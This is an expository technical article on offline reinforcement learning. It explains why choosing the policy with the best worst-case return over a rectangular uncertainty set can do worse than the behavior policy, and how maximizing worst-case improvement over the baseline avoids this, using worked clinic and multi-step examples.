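# Why maximizing worst-case return can fail to beat the behavior policy

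## Learning a new policy from the records of an old one

Offline reinforcement learning, or batch reinforcement learning, is a branch of machine learning that uses only existing records to find good rules for making sequences of decisions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, observes the results and adjusts. In the offline setting, the program learns from a log of an earlier rule's decisions and their results, and nobody can try anything new until the new rule goes into service. Before allowing that, the people who run the system usually require that the new rule do no worse than the old one.

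A finite log leaves some facts about the environment uncertain, and a cautious designer assumes the worst about them. Two common ways to do this are to choose the policy with the highest worst-case return, or to choose the policy with the highest worst-case improvement over the old one. A policy chosen the first way can still do worse than the policy it replaces.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) trace the interest in learning from logs to settings where people are part of the environment, such as patients in a clinical trial, students in an online course or customers of a business. Accurate simulators of people are hard to build, so a program learning by trial and error would have to make its early mistakes on real people, whereas a log comes from the system's normal operation. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche,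 Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) argue for caution with policies learned from logs because, in crop management or clinical tests, a treatment's outcome may take years to show, and a bad update can do damage all that time.

### A clinic as a Markov decision process

Suppose a clinic treats one chronic illness. At each monthly visit, a doctor sorts the patient into one of 25 conditions and gives one of four treatments, following a written rule. The doctor records the condition, the treatment, a score for how the month went, and the condition at the next visit.

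The standard mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set X of states (the conditions) and a set A of actions (the treatments). The reward r(x, a) is the score for using action a in state x, and the transition probability P(x′ | x, a) is the chance that the next state is x′. The initial distribution p₀ gives the probability of each state at the first visit. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. This assumption is restrictive for patients, because if it matters that a drug failed last spring, the state has to include that failure.

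A policy π assigns each state an action or a probability distribution over actions. The clinic's written rule is a policy. It is called the *behavior policy* because it was in use while the log was collected, and the *baseline policy*, written π_B, because a new policy must not perform worse than it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) uses both names for the same policy, as does most of the literature. Sometimes nobody has the baseline in writing. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives the examples of dialogue systems, pharmaceutical tests and crop management, where people supervise the data collection, and estimates the baseline from the log before trying to improve on it.

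The *return* of a policy is the single number by which these methods judge it:

ρ(π, P) = E[ r(x₀, a₀) + γ r(x₁, a₁) + γ² r(x₂, a₂) + … ]

E is the average over all randomness, including any in the policy. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.95, a reward twenty visits away counts for about 36% of the same reward today. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, mentions an interpretation from the 1950s that fits the clinic fairly well, in which 1 − γ is the chance at each step that the process ends and yields no more reward. With γ = 0.95, that would mean one patient in twenty leaves for good each month.

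The return has two arguments because the same policy earns different amounts in different models of the environment. The clinic chooses the policy π but does not know the true transition probabilities P*.

### The model that the counts suggest

Let N(x, a) be the number of times that action a appears in state x in the log. The estimated model P̂ sets every transition probability to the observed frequency. Suppose doctors gave the strong dose 100 times to patients in some middling condition, and a month later 60 of them were better, 30 unchanged and 10 worse. Then P̂ gives those three outcomes the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. (Rewards can have estimation errors too, but the argument is the same if the clinic knows them exactly, and the formulas are shorter.)

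The direct approach is to treat P̂ as correct and compute its best policy. Jiang and Xie call this "certainty equivalence", and Laroche and colleagues call it Basic RL. It works well when every count is large, but it can go badly wrong with small counts because the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) stress this sensitivity in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*.

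Maximization makes the sensitivity worse. If the log has only two patients with a given condition who received a given treatment, and both recovered, the probability of recovery under P̂ is 1. The computed policy will then very likely give that treatment to everyone with that condition. The clinic has 100 pairs of condition and treatment, each with its own estimate, and picking the maximum favors estimates that are too high by chance.

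### How far the truth may lie from the estimate

Instead of trusting one model, the designer can keep every model that the data do not rule out. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, measure the distance between two distributions over next states by the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences in probability over all next states. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no outcome in common. They assume that for every state and action

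‖P*(· | x, a) − P̂(· | x, a)‖₁ ≤ e(x, a),

and they derive an error function e from the counts:

e(x, a) = √[ (2 / N(x, a)) · log( |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ ) ].

Here |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, the logarithm is natural, and δ is the probability of failure the designer will accept.

The formula follows from a known inequality for observed frequencies. With N independent samples from one state and action, the chance that the L1 distance reaches ε is at most (2^|X| − 2) · exp(−Nε²/2). The term 2^|X| appears because the L1 distance is twice the largest error on any set of next states, and |X| states form 2^|X| sets. Setting ε to e(x, a) makes the chance of failure for one pair less than δ / (|X| |A|). The chances of failure for all |X| |A| pairs then add up to at most δ, so the bound holds for all pairs at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

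The *uncertainty set* Ξ contains every model ξ that lies within these distances of the estimate:

Ξ = { ξ : ‖ξ(· | x, a) − P̂(· | x, a)‖₁ ≤ e(x, a) for every x and a }.

The true model P* is in Ξ with probability at least 1 − δ. Otherwise, any guarantee that depends on Ξ containing P* no longer applies.

For the clinic, with 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 24.9. An L1 distance of e allows a share e/2 of the probability to move from some outcomes to others, because moved probability adds to the distance twice, once at the outcome it leaves and once at the outcome it reaches.

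| Visits N(x, a) | e(x, a) | Share of the probability that can move |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.04 | all of it |
| 50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 5% |

After 100 visits, Ξ still contains models in which the strong dose helps 25% of those patients instead of 60%. With 12 visits or fewer, e exceeds 2 and the bound excludes no models.

These margins are wide because the bound must cover every set of outcomes for all 100 pairs at once. The ordinary standard error of a frequency of 0.6 in 100 trials is about 0.05, and the bound allows an error seven times as large. The number of states accounts for most of the total of 24.9, contributing 25 log 2, or 17.3. The confidence level matters much less, and raising it from 95% to 99% increases e at 100 visits only from 0.71 to 0.73. One of the test problems of Laroche and colleagues is a five-by-five grid with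 four possible moves, the same dimensions as the clinic. They remark that in all their experiments the largest error over states and actions would equal 2, so a guarantee that depends on that error is empty.

The width of Ξ also varies, and where it is narrow largely depends on the behavior policy. If the clinic's rule always prescribes the mild dose in some condition, the counts for the other three treatments there are zero, and Ξ does not constrain their effects at all. *Coverage* is how well the log represents the states and actions that a given policy would visit. The old policy tends to have better coverage than its rivals because it generated the log, but its coverage may still be incomplete. Few patients reach the rarest conditions, so the log has little data on them even under the standard treatment. The old policy's return is therefore uncertain as well.

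### An adversary who picks the model

The L1 bound applies to each state-action pair separately. Choosing one permitted distribution for the strong dose in the middling condition does not restrict the choice for the mild dose, or for any other condition. An uncertainty set with this property is called *rectangular*, like a rectangle where fixing one coordinate leaves the other free.

A rectangular set is a convenient way to describe uncertainty, but it is not always realistic. For example, we may be unsure whether a drug works in this population at all. The answer would shift the drug's outcome probabilities in all conditions together, but a rectangular set also includes models in which the drug cures patients in one condition and harms those in the next. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, calls rectangularity a sort of independence assumption and acknowledges that it is not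 always appropriate.

A *robust MDP* is an MDP with an uncertainty set in place of a single known model. Theorists usually present it as a game. The designer commits to a policy, and an adversary, often under the name of Nature, sees the policy and picks the model in Ξ in which it earns least. Since the adversary responds to the policy, the worst model for one policy is in general not the worst model for another. The designer's best choice in this game solves

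max_π min_{ξ∈Ξ} ρ(π, ξ).

This is the *worst-case return objective*, also known as max-min, robust or absolute pessimism. As long as P* is in Ξ, the chosen policy's true return is at least the value of the game, but the formula does not include the old policy.

Rectangularity makes the game easy to solve, because the adversary's choice splits into separate small problems. Let V(x) be the best worst-case return that the designer can secure from state x onward. Then

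V(x) = max_a min_p [ r(x, a) + γ Σ p(x′) V(x′) ],

where the sum runs over next states x′, and p ranges over the distributions within e(x, a) of the estimate P̂(· | x, a). A program can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side over and over. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less, so the guesses converge to the answer.

With the L1 bound, the adversary reaches the inner minimum by moving e/2 of the probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one. Suppose the three outcomes of the strong dose have values 10 (better), 6 (unchanged) and 2 (worse), with an average of 8 under P̂, and the worst of the 25 conditions has value 0. After 100 visits, the adversary can move 35% of the probability from "better" to that worst condition, even if no patient in the log ever went there directly. This lowers the average to about 4.5. For a treatment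 with 12 visits or fewer, the average drops to 0, however good the recorded results were.

Without rectangularity, much of this no longer holds. Grand-Clément shows that for general uncertainty sets, computing the worst-case return of just one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect none. The best policy may also need to depend on the whole history, since early transitions can reveal which model the adversary picked. In a weaker form of rectangularity, the adversary chooses separately for each state but jointly across the actions there. This form keeps most of the good properties if the set is also convex.

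Satia and Lave published the first paper on robust MDPs in 1973. The form now in use comes from two 2005 papers, one by Nilim and El Ghaoui and the other the published version of Iyengar's report. Both construct uncertainty sets from statistical confidence regions and show that solving the robust problem takes only slightly more computation than solving an ordinary MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, extends this work by using a history of observations to construct a confidence region for the unknown parameters, then finding the policy with the highest worst-case performance over that region.

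### What counts as a safe improvement

Petrik and colleagues call a policy *safe* if its true return is at least that of the baseline, ρ(π, P*) ≥ ρ(π_B, P*). No method can promise this outright, because P* is unknown and an unlucky log can mislead anyone. *Safe policy improvement* therefore means returning a policy π that satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(π, P*) ≥ ρ(π_B, P*) − ζ,

where ζ ≥ 0 is a stated tolerance, equal to zero in the strict version. Both returns refer to the same model, the true one.

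Authors define the probability differently. Petrik and colleagues treat the true model as fixed and the log as random, so δ bounds the chance of drawing a misleading log. Laroche and colleagues begin by treating the log as fixed and taking the probability over the models that remain plausible given that log. Their starting criterion also selects the policy with the highest expected return among those that meet the safety condition.

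Meeting the safety condition is not enough to make a method useful, because the baseline π_B always meets it. A method could ignore the data, return π_B, and still count as safe. "Safe" is also narrower here than in ordinary speech. It concerns an average over patients, so a safe policy can still be worse than the baseline for some of them, and if the baseline is poor, a safe replacement may be poor too.

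Petrik and colleagues turned the definition into something to optimize. Their motivating case is a company, hospital or investor with a strategy in use and a batch of data from it, where the manager will not deploy an untested policy without some guarantee relative to current practice. They look for the policy that beats the baseline by the largest margin that holds in every model of Ξ:

max_π min_{ξ∈Ξ} [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ].

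This is the *baseline-regret objective*, or relative pessimism. Regret is the baseline's return minus the new policy's, so maximizing the worst-case improvement is the same as minimizing the worst-case regret. The adversary still picks one model ξ, and both policies are evaluated in it. *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (Russel, 2019) lists worst-case return and baseline regret as separate categories of robust method.

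## How a worst-case policy loses to the policy that logged the data

Let π_R be a policy that solves the worst-case return problem, and suppose that the true model P* is in Ξ. Then

ρ(π_R, P*) ≥ min_{ξ∈Ξ} ρ(π_R, ξ) ≥ min_{ξ∈Ξ} ρ(π_B, ξ).

The left inequality holds because P* is one of the models over which the minimum runs. The right one holds because the baseline is itself a candidate, and π_R has the best worst case of all candidates. So the clinic can count on earning at least what its old rule would earn in the old rule's worst model. But that model is probably not the true one, and in the true model the old rule may earn far more. The most that the clinic can lose by switching follows by subtraction:

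ρ(π_B, P*) − ρ(π_R, P*) ≤ ρ(π_B, P*) − min_{ξ∈Ξ} ρ(π_B, ξ).

The right-hand side is the amount by which the worst case understates the baseline's return. The clinic can lose only a little if every model in Ξ gives the baseline nearly the same return, but the inequality allows a large loss if those returns vary widely.

### The same inequality as an argument for pessimism

The same derivation works for any other policy in place of the baseline. The worst-case policy's return falls short of that policy's true return by at most the amount by which the worst-case estimate understates it. Jiang and Xie derive this first for a bandit problem, which is an MDP with a single state, and call it a general lesson about maximizing lower confidence bounds.

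Theorists mostly treat the inequality as an advantage, and for their purpose it is. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) shows that picking the option with the highest estimated value leads to a loss, relative to the best option, of at most the sum of two terms. The first is small if at least one good option has an estimate that is not much too low. The second is the largest overestimate among all options, so a single bad overestimate can spoil the choice. If no estimate exceeds the true value, the second term disappears. Worst-case estimates over Ξ meet this condition whenever P* is in Ξ, and Buckman and colleagues note that their main pessimistic method amounts to building a robust MDP from the data and solving it.

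Their example has 1,000 actions. One pays off 99% of the time, and the log contains 10,000 trials of it. The other 999 pay off 1% of the time, with one trial each. At least one of those single trials almost certainly succeeded, so a chooser who picks the highest average takes a bad action with a perfect record. Max-min compares lower bounds instead and takes the good action. If the behavior policy picked actions in the proportions of the log, it earned about 0.90 per decision, and max-min improves on it by 0.09.

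Max-min does well here because the log is most informative about the best action. To see what happens otherwise, it helps to keep a term that the usual proof throws away. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets* (2022) writes the loss as an exact sum of three terms before bounding it. With the baseline as the comparator, and with u(π) = ρ(π, P*) − min_ξ ρ(π, ξ) for the understatement of policy π, the sum is

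loss = u(π_B) + [ min_ξ ρ(π_B, ξ) − min_ξ ρ(π_R, ξ) ] − u(π_R).

The bracket is never positive, because π_R has the best worst case. The last term is never positive either, and the usual proof drops it too. Keeping it gives a sharper bound:

loss ≤ u(π_B) − u(π_R).

Max-min can therefore lose to the baseline only if it understates the baseline's return by more than it understates the return of the policy it chooses. Buckman and colleagues make a related point about "blind pessimism", which subtracts the same large constant from every policy's estimate. This produces valid lower bounds but does not change which policy ranks highest. Pessimism affects the choice only through differences in uncertainty between policies, and those differences can favor another policy over the baseline.

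### A certain 3 against an uncertain 8

Suppose the clinic can keep its current treatment or switch to a new one with a known return of 3. The current treatment's true return is 8, but the clinic can only infer from its data that the return is between 2 and 10. The worst case is 2 for the current treatment and 3 for the new one, so the max-min choice is to switch, which lowers the return from 8 to 3.

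The worst-case policy still meets its guarantee, since its return of 3 exceeds the baseline's worst case of 2. The general bound allows it to fall short of the baseline's true return of 8 by up to 8 − 2 = 6. Choosing a new treatment with a known return of 2.01 would have meant a loss of 5.99, almost the full amount, so no tighter bound is possible from the baseline's worst case and true return alone.

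The upper end of the interval does not affect the max-min choice, which would be the same if the current treatment's return might be as high as 1,000, or if another year of data narrowed the interval to between 2 and 8.5. Someone who needs a return of at least 3, perhaps to cover a fixed cost, has a good reason to choose this way. That reason does not apply to a clinic that only wants to avoid doing worse than it does now, because the value of 2 matters to it only if the current treatment actually returns 2.

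The example needs an alternative that the clinic understands better than its own practice, even though that practice produced the log. This can happen when the alternative's outcome is known from outside the log. For example, a company may be able to sell an asset at a listed price. It can also happen when the alternative has few uncertain steps between the decision and the reward, while current practice takes many steps to reach the reward.

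Max-min can also go wrong when the clinic has too little data on any action. If the counts are so small that the L1 bound excludes no distribution, the adversary can send the patient to the worst state after any action. Every action then has the same worst-case future return, so max-min chooses the one with the highest immediate reward.

Suppose a disease has two conditions, sick and well, and the scores are known. For sick patients, a painkiller scores 6 this month and leaves them sick, while a cure scores 4 this month and makes them well. Well patients score 10 every month after that. The baseline policy prescribes the cure, and at γ = 0.95 its true return for a sick patient is 4 + 0.95 × 200 = 194. If the log is uninformative, the adversary can keep every patient sick, so in the worst case the cure scores 4 a month and the painkiller 6. Max-min therefore prescribes the painkiller forever,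 based only on its higher score this month, and its true return is 120, which is 74 less than the baseline's.

### Why the old policy can look bad in a model built from its own data

The old policy generated the log, so one might expect Ξ to pin down its return. Petrik and colleagues bound how far any policy's return can differ between the true model and another model in Ξ:

|ρ(π, P*) − ρ(π, ξ)| ≤ [ 2γR_max / (1 − γ)² ] · ē(π).

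R_max is the largest possible absolute reward, and ē(π) is the average of the error function e over the states and actions that π visits in the true model, with later visits weighted less. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) accounts for how much future reward a wrong transition can affect, and the other for how many transitions can be wrong.

Setting π = π_B turns this into a bound on how much max-min can lose to the baseline. At γ = 0.95, the bound is 760 R_max times the average error. No two returns can differ by more than 40 R_max, so the bound is informative only when the average error is below about 0.053. With the clinic's 25 conditions and 4 treatments, reaching that error takes about 18,000 visits to each condition-treatment pair that the old rule uses. The true worst-case loss is often smaller than the bound, but it does depend mainly on the width of Ξ along the baseline's own path.

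That width depends on how the behavior policy spreads its visits. Suppose the log has 400 visits for one condition. If the doctors always gave the same treatment, e is 0.35. If they gave all four equally often, each has 100 visits and an e of 0.71, so the average error doubles. In general, spreading visits evenly over k actions multiplies the average error by √k. Rarely taken actions account for a larger share of the average error than of the decisions. If one treatment has 388 of the visits and the others have 4 each, those three account for 3% of the decisions but about 15% of the average error, because 4 visits are too few to rule out any possible effect.

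Requiring the intervals to cover all pairs at once also widens each one, but the width grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. With 20 uncertain steps and two outcomes at each, each interval is about 35% wider.

Rectangularity is usually more harmful than either of these. Grand-Clément explains that under a rectangular set, finding the worst model for a fixed policy is itself an MDP, in which the adversary's actions are the permitted distributions. The adversary can therefore plan ahead, and a single model is worst for every starting state. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), which proposes an alternative to rectangular sets, warns that the adversary's freedom under such sets can lead to highly conservative solutions.

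### Twenty steps with a small chance of failure

Consider a 20-step procedure. Finishing all 20 steps earns 1, but if any step fails, the procedure ends with no reward. At each step, the operator can continue or stop and collect 0.10 for certain. The baseline always continues. Every run ends within 20 steps, so the discount factor can be 1.

The log has 100 visits to each step, and each step failed once. The estimated chance of failure is therefore 1% at each step, and the baseline's estimated return is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. (The example ignores that in a real log of 100 runs, later steps would have somewhat fewer visits because failed runs never reach them.)

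Now take the worst case. With two outcomes, the inequality behind the L1 bound limits the chance of an error of ε or more to 2·exp(−Nε²/2). Splitting δ = 0.05 over 20 steps allows 0.0025 for each, and therefore

ε = √[ (2/100) · log(2/0.0025) ] ≈ 0.366.

The adversary can move half of this, about 0.18, from success to failure. The chance of failure at each step becomes about 0.19, so the baseline's worst-case return is 0.807²⁰, or about 0.014. This is less than the 0.10 from stopping, so the max-min policy stops at the first step. If the estimates are right, it gets 0.10 where the baseline would get 0.82. The loss is 0.72, below the general bound of 0.80.

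A worst-case success rate of 81% is tolerable for one step, but max-min compounds it over 20 steps. An operator following max-min with 10 steps to go would continue, because the worst-case value of continuing is 0.117. With 11 steps to go, that value falls to 0.095, which is less than stopping is worth, so the operator stops. The log is equally good at every step, so the decision changes only because the reward is further away.

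The same data give a much higher lower bound on the baseline's return when it is estimated directly from the runs. Each of the 100 runs is one observation with a return of 1 or 0, and the average is 0.82. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average exceeds the true mean by t or more is at most exp(−2·100·t²), which equals 5% at t = 0.12. The baseline's return is therefore above about 0.70 with 95% confidence. The comparison is fair because the L1 bound for two outcomes is Hoeffding's inequality in different notation. Raising the model-based worst case to 0.70 would take more than 50,000 visits to each step.

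The average return has one error, while the worst-case model has 20, all in the same direction and at their limit. At any one step, the chance of an underestimate that large is at most 0.00125. If the samples at different steps are independent, the chance of one at all 20 steps is less than 1 in 10⁵⁸. A rectangular set still includes this combination because each of the 20 values is acceptable by itself.

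A constraint that ties the steps together does exclude it. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all 2,000 observations at once, shows with 95% confidence that the 20 failure chances add up to at most about 0.75. The chance of finishing is at least 1 minus that sum, or about 0.25, however the adversary distributes the failures, and that is enough for max-min to continue.

Part of the failure also comes from Hoeffding's bound, which is loose for rare events because its width depends on the number of trials and not on how many of them failed. With one failure in 100 trials and the confidence split the same way, an exact binomial calculation caps each failure chance at about 7.9%. The baseline's worst case then rises to 0.19, and max-min no longer stops for 0.10. It would still stop for 0.20 and lose about 0.62.

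The average return of the logged runs measures only the policy that produced them. To evaluate a different policy from complete runs, a designer has to reweight each run by how much more likely the new policy was to produce it, and the weights multiply over the steps. Jiang and Xie call the result the curse of horizon. If the new policy can be twice as likely as the old one to take a given action, a run of 20 steps can get a weight of 2²⁰, about a million. Designers therefore build models to evaluate new policies, and a worst-case comparison uses the same model to evaluate the old policy, even where a direct average would estimate its return better. A designer could add the average as a constraint and keep only models in which the baseline's return is at least 0.70. That would prevent the failure in this example, but the set of models would no longer be rectangular, and the simple recursion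 would no longer solve the problem.

### When the loss goes away

A policy that maximizes worst-case return cannot do worse than the baseline if the designer knows the baseline's transitions exactly. Petrik and colleagues prove this as part of a result about their own objective, the worst-case improvement over the baseline. Suppose that e(x, π_B(x)) = 0 for every state x, so that all models in Ξ have the same transition probabilities under the baseline, however uncertain the other actions are. Then ρ(π_B, ξ) is the same number for every ξ. Subtracting a constant does not change which policy is best, so maximizing the worst-case improvement and maximizing the worst-case return have the same solutions. Every such solution is safe, and finding one takes polynomial time. (The 2016 preprint prints "arg min" over policies in this proposition, but it should be "arg max".)

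In practice the transitions are never known exactly, though Petrik and colleagues argue that the baseline's are often known well. Even good estimates may not be accurate enough over many steps. In the 20-step procedure, the baseline produced every observation and each step had 100 visits, but the error at each step is multiplied by the number of steps over which it accumulates, so an uncertainty of 0.18 that would be tolerable in a single decision is ruinous over 20.

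More data do help. Theorem 7 of Jiang and Xie bounds the loss to any comparison policy π_cp, with high probability, by a constant times

[ V_max / (1 − γ) ] · √[ C · log(|F| |Π| / δ) / n ].

Here n is the number of logged transitions, V_max is the largest possible return, F is the set of value functions the method can represent, and Π is the set of policies it considers. C measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often π_cp visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. If π_cp does something the behavior policy never tries, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. For the behavior policy itself, C = 1, because its visits have the same distribution as the data. The bound on the loss to the behavior policy therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it.

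The theorem concerns a version of max-min that uses value functions and assumes that F can represent them. Jiang and Xie add that maximizing the worst-case return over a set of models has a similar guarantee, without the term for the number of policies. In both versions the set must be calibrated: wide enough to contain the truth and no wider than the data require.

In the 20-step procedure, with the estimated failure chances held at 1% and taken to be correct, the improvement looks like this:

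| Visits per step | Added to each failure chance | Baseline's worst case | Most that max-min can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.183 | 0.014 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 0.091 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 1,600 | 0.046 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.79 | 0.03 |

The possible loss shrinks at the square-root rate only when there is a lot of data. Going from 100 to 400 visits cuts it by only an eighth, because the adversary can still ruin most runs. From 100,000 visits onward, ten times as much data cuts it by a factor of about three, as the theorem predicts.

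The last column is the loss against the least favorable alternative, a guaranteed payment just above the baseline's worst case. With the payment fixed at 0.10, the actual loss is 0.72 up to about 340 visits per step. Beyond that it is zero, because the max-min policy continues instead of taking the payment. A test of a max-min policy on one problem may therefore show no loss, even though a small change in the alternative or the amount of data could produce a large one.

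Stronger theorems exist, but they compare a policy with the optimal policy, not the behavior policy. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) split the loss against the optimal policy into parts. These include spurious correlation, which comes from actions that look good by chance in a small sample, and intrinsic uncertainty, which comes from poor data about the optimal policy's path. Pessimism removes the first, but no method can remove the second. For a class of problems with linear structure, they show that the guarantee for their pessimistic method matches the best possible one up to factors of the dimension and the horizon.

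Every method risks falling short of the optimal policy, because that policy is unknown. But the baseline is known, so a method can avoid doing worse than the baseline by returning it, whatever the data.

The set is also hard to calibrate. A set that is too wide makes the baseline look worse than it is, while one that is too narrow may exclude the true model, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that in their setting maximizing a pessimistic return improves on the behavior policy only for certain values of the parameter that controls the pessimism. They say that choosing that value from the log alone is a difficult open question.

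### What the designer knows besides the counts

The designer often knows that different parts of the environment share a cause. For example, a robot's motor may fail with the same probability in every room. A rectangular set leaves out this knowledge.

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) describes a method for pooling data from state-action pairs whose outcomes follow the same distribution. The designer labels every transition with an expression such as p or 1 − p, without having to know the value of p. If two pairs have the same set of labels, the method adds their counts together. If they share one transition probability but differ in the others, it keeps their counts separate, because replacing only the shared entry could leave probabilities that do not add up to 1.

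Suppose all 20 steps of the procedure share one failure chance. The 100 visits to each step then give 2,000 observations of a single unknown quantity, and δ no longer needs to be split. The L1 bound falls from 0.366 to 0.061, which adds about 0.03 to the failure chance instead of 0.18. The baseline's worst case rises from 0.014 to about 0.44, and max-min continues, on the same data and at the same confidence.

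Engelen and colleagues applied the idea to SPIBB rather than to max-min. SPIBB, the method of Laroche and colleagues, copies the behavior policy wherever a state-action pair has fewer visits than a threshold. Pooling gives more pairs enough visits to meet the threshold. They compared the versions on five problems, with 1,024 random repetitions each. Pooling reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100 on a gridworld and on a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. It made no difference on a version of Pac-Man, because no two pairs shared their probabilities.

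Pooling also made the worst repetitions fall further below the behavior policy on three of the five problems. An error in the estimate of a shared probability affects every pair that uses it. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 visits suppressed the effect while still reducing the data needed. All the observed losses stayed within the tolerance ζ that the method's guarantee allows, though that tolerance was large, about 41 for the lower threshold and 19 for the higher one.

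The labels can be wrong, and more data doesn't automatically correct them. If 19 of the steps fail 0.5% of the time and one fails 10.5% of the time, the pooled estimate is still 1%, with an upper limit of about 4%. Because 10.5% is above that limit, the true model is outside the set, and the max-min guarantee no longer applies.

Knowing how a system works can reduce uncertainty even more than pooling can. In one of Petrik and colleagues' test problems, a battery's owner buys and sells energy. The charge and the price together give 1,000 state-action pairs, but engineers understand the physics of charging well. Once the charge transitions are fixed, the only remaining uncertainty is how prices move among 10 levels. The owner's actions don't affect how prices move, so price data from the old policy apply equally to any new one.

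*Robust Markov Decision Process* covers a case between full sharing and full independence, in which the transitions of different states depend on a common set of uncertain factors. The adversary chooses the factors, and each choice affects many states at once. An efficient algorithm can still find the policy with the best worst-case return if the factors meet a certain condition. In both of the paper's computational examples, the resulting policies improved worst-case and empirical performance and still performed reasonably under the estimated model.

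## Maximizing the worst-case improvement over the baseline

Unlike max-min, the baseline-regret objective compares each candidate with the baseline, in one model at a time. Its solution, which Petrik and colleagues call π_S, solves

max_π min_{ξ∈Ξ} [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ].

For each candidate policy π, the adversary chooses the model where π's return minus the baseline's return is lowest. This difference is π's worst-case improvement, and it is negative if π does worse than the baseline in that model. The designer picks the candidate with the highest worst-case improvement.

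Take the clinic that could replace a treatment whose return is somewhere between 2 and 10 with a new one known to return 3. The adversary now picks the model in which the current treatment returns 10, so the worst-case improvement from switching is 3 − 10 = −7. Staying has a worst-case improvement of 0, so the clinic stays and keeps earning the true return of 8. Under max-min, it would have switched and earned 3.

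### Why the chosen policy is safe

The proof starts by entering the baseline as a candidate against itself. In every model, its return minus its own return is zero, so its worst-case improvement is exactly 0, however uncertain the return may be. Since π_S has the highest worst-case improvement of all candidates, its own is at least 0. And if P* is in Ξ, the improvement in P* cannot be below the minimum over Ξ. In symbols,

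ρ(π_S, P*) − ρ(π_B, P*) ≥ min_{ξ∈Ξ} [ ρ(π_S, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ] ≥ min_{ξ∈Ξ} [ ρ(π_B, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ] = 0.

With the L1 uncertainty set, π_S therefore meets the strict safety condition, with no tolerance ζ. For max-min, the same steps show only that the policy's return is at least the baseline's worst-case return, not its true return.

The proof needs only that P* is in Ξ and that the baseline is among the candidates. Ξ does not have to be rectangular or narrow. A wider Ξ gives the adversary more models, which can lower the worst-case improvement of every other candidate but leaves the baseline's at 0. Poor data therefore push the choice toward the baseline. In the example of the painkiller and the cure, the clinic gave up the cure under max-min because the log was uninformative. When it maximizes worst-case improvement instead, it keeps the cure, because the adversary can respond to the painkiller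 by choosing the model in which the cure works, where the painkiller does 74 worse than the cure.

The baseline can be a different policy from the one that produced the log. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proves safety for any baseline and illustrates it with an example of five positions in a row. An agent starts in the middle, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. The log comes from a policy that always goes left, while the baseline always goes right. A typical offline method goes left for the 0.1 because the log has no data on the right-hand side. Under the baseline-regret objective, the adversary responds to that choice by selecting a model in which going right gives a high reward. The agent can avoid doing worse than the baseline in such models only by copying it, even in positions that are missing from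 the log.

Safety does not imply improvement. If the baseline is the best policy in even one model of Ξ, no candidate can beat it there, and the highest worst-case improvement is zero. This happens in the 20-step procedure, where the baseline of always continuing is the best policy in the estimated model. The objective therefore returns the baseline, whereas max-min stopped at the first step.

*ARMOR* (Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the baseline was chosen by max-min over Ξ, no policy is guaranteed to improve on it across the models in Ξ. A policy that beat the baseline in every model would also have a higher worst-case return, so max-min would have chosen that policy instead. The same holds for a baseline chosen by the baseline-regret objective, so running the method again with its own output as the baseline gains nothing without new data.

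### Uncertainty that both policies share

Petrik and colleagues give an example with two decisions. At the first, the baseline receives a reward of 0 and another policy receives 1. Both then reach the same state and take the same action, which is worth either +10 or −10 after discounting, but the data are insufficient to determine which.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's return | 11 | −9 |
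| Baseline's return | 10 | −10 |
| Improvement | 1 | 1 |

The rival is better than the baseline by 1 in both models, so its worst-case improvement is 1, even though their ranges, −9 to 11 and −10 to 10, overlap almost entirely.

This works because the adversary must evaluate both policies in the same model. If it could use a separate model for each, it could compare the rival's return of −9 with the baseline's return of 10, a difference of −19 that cannot occur in any single model. The baseline would even score 20 below itself. Some acceptance tests compare policies this way.

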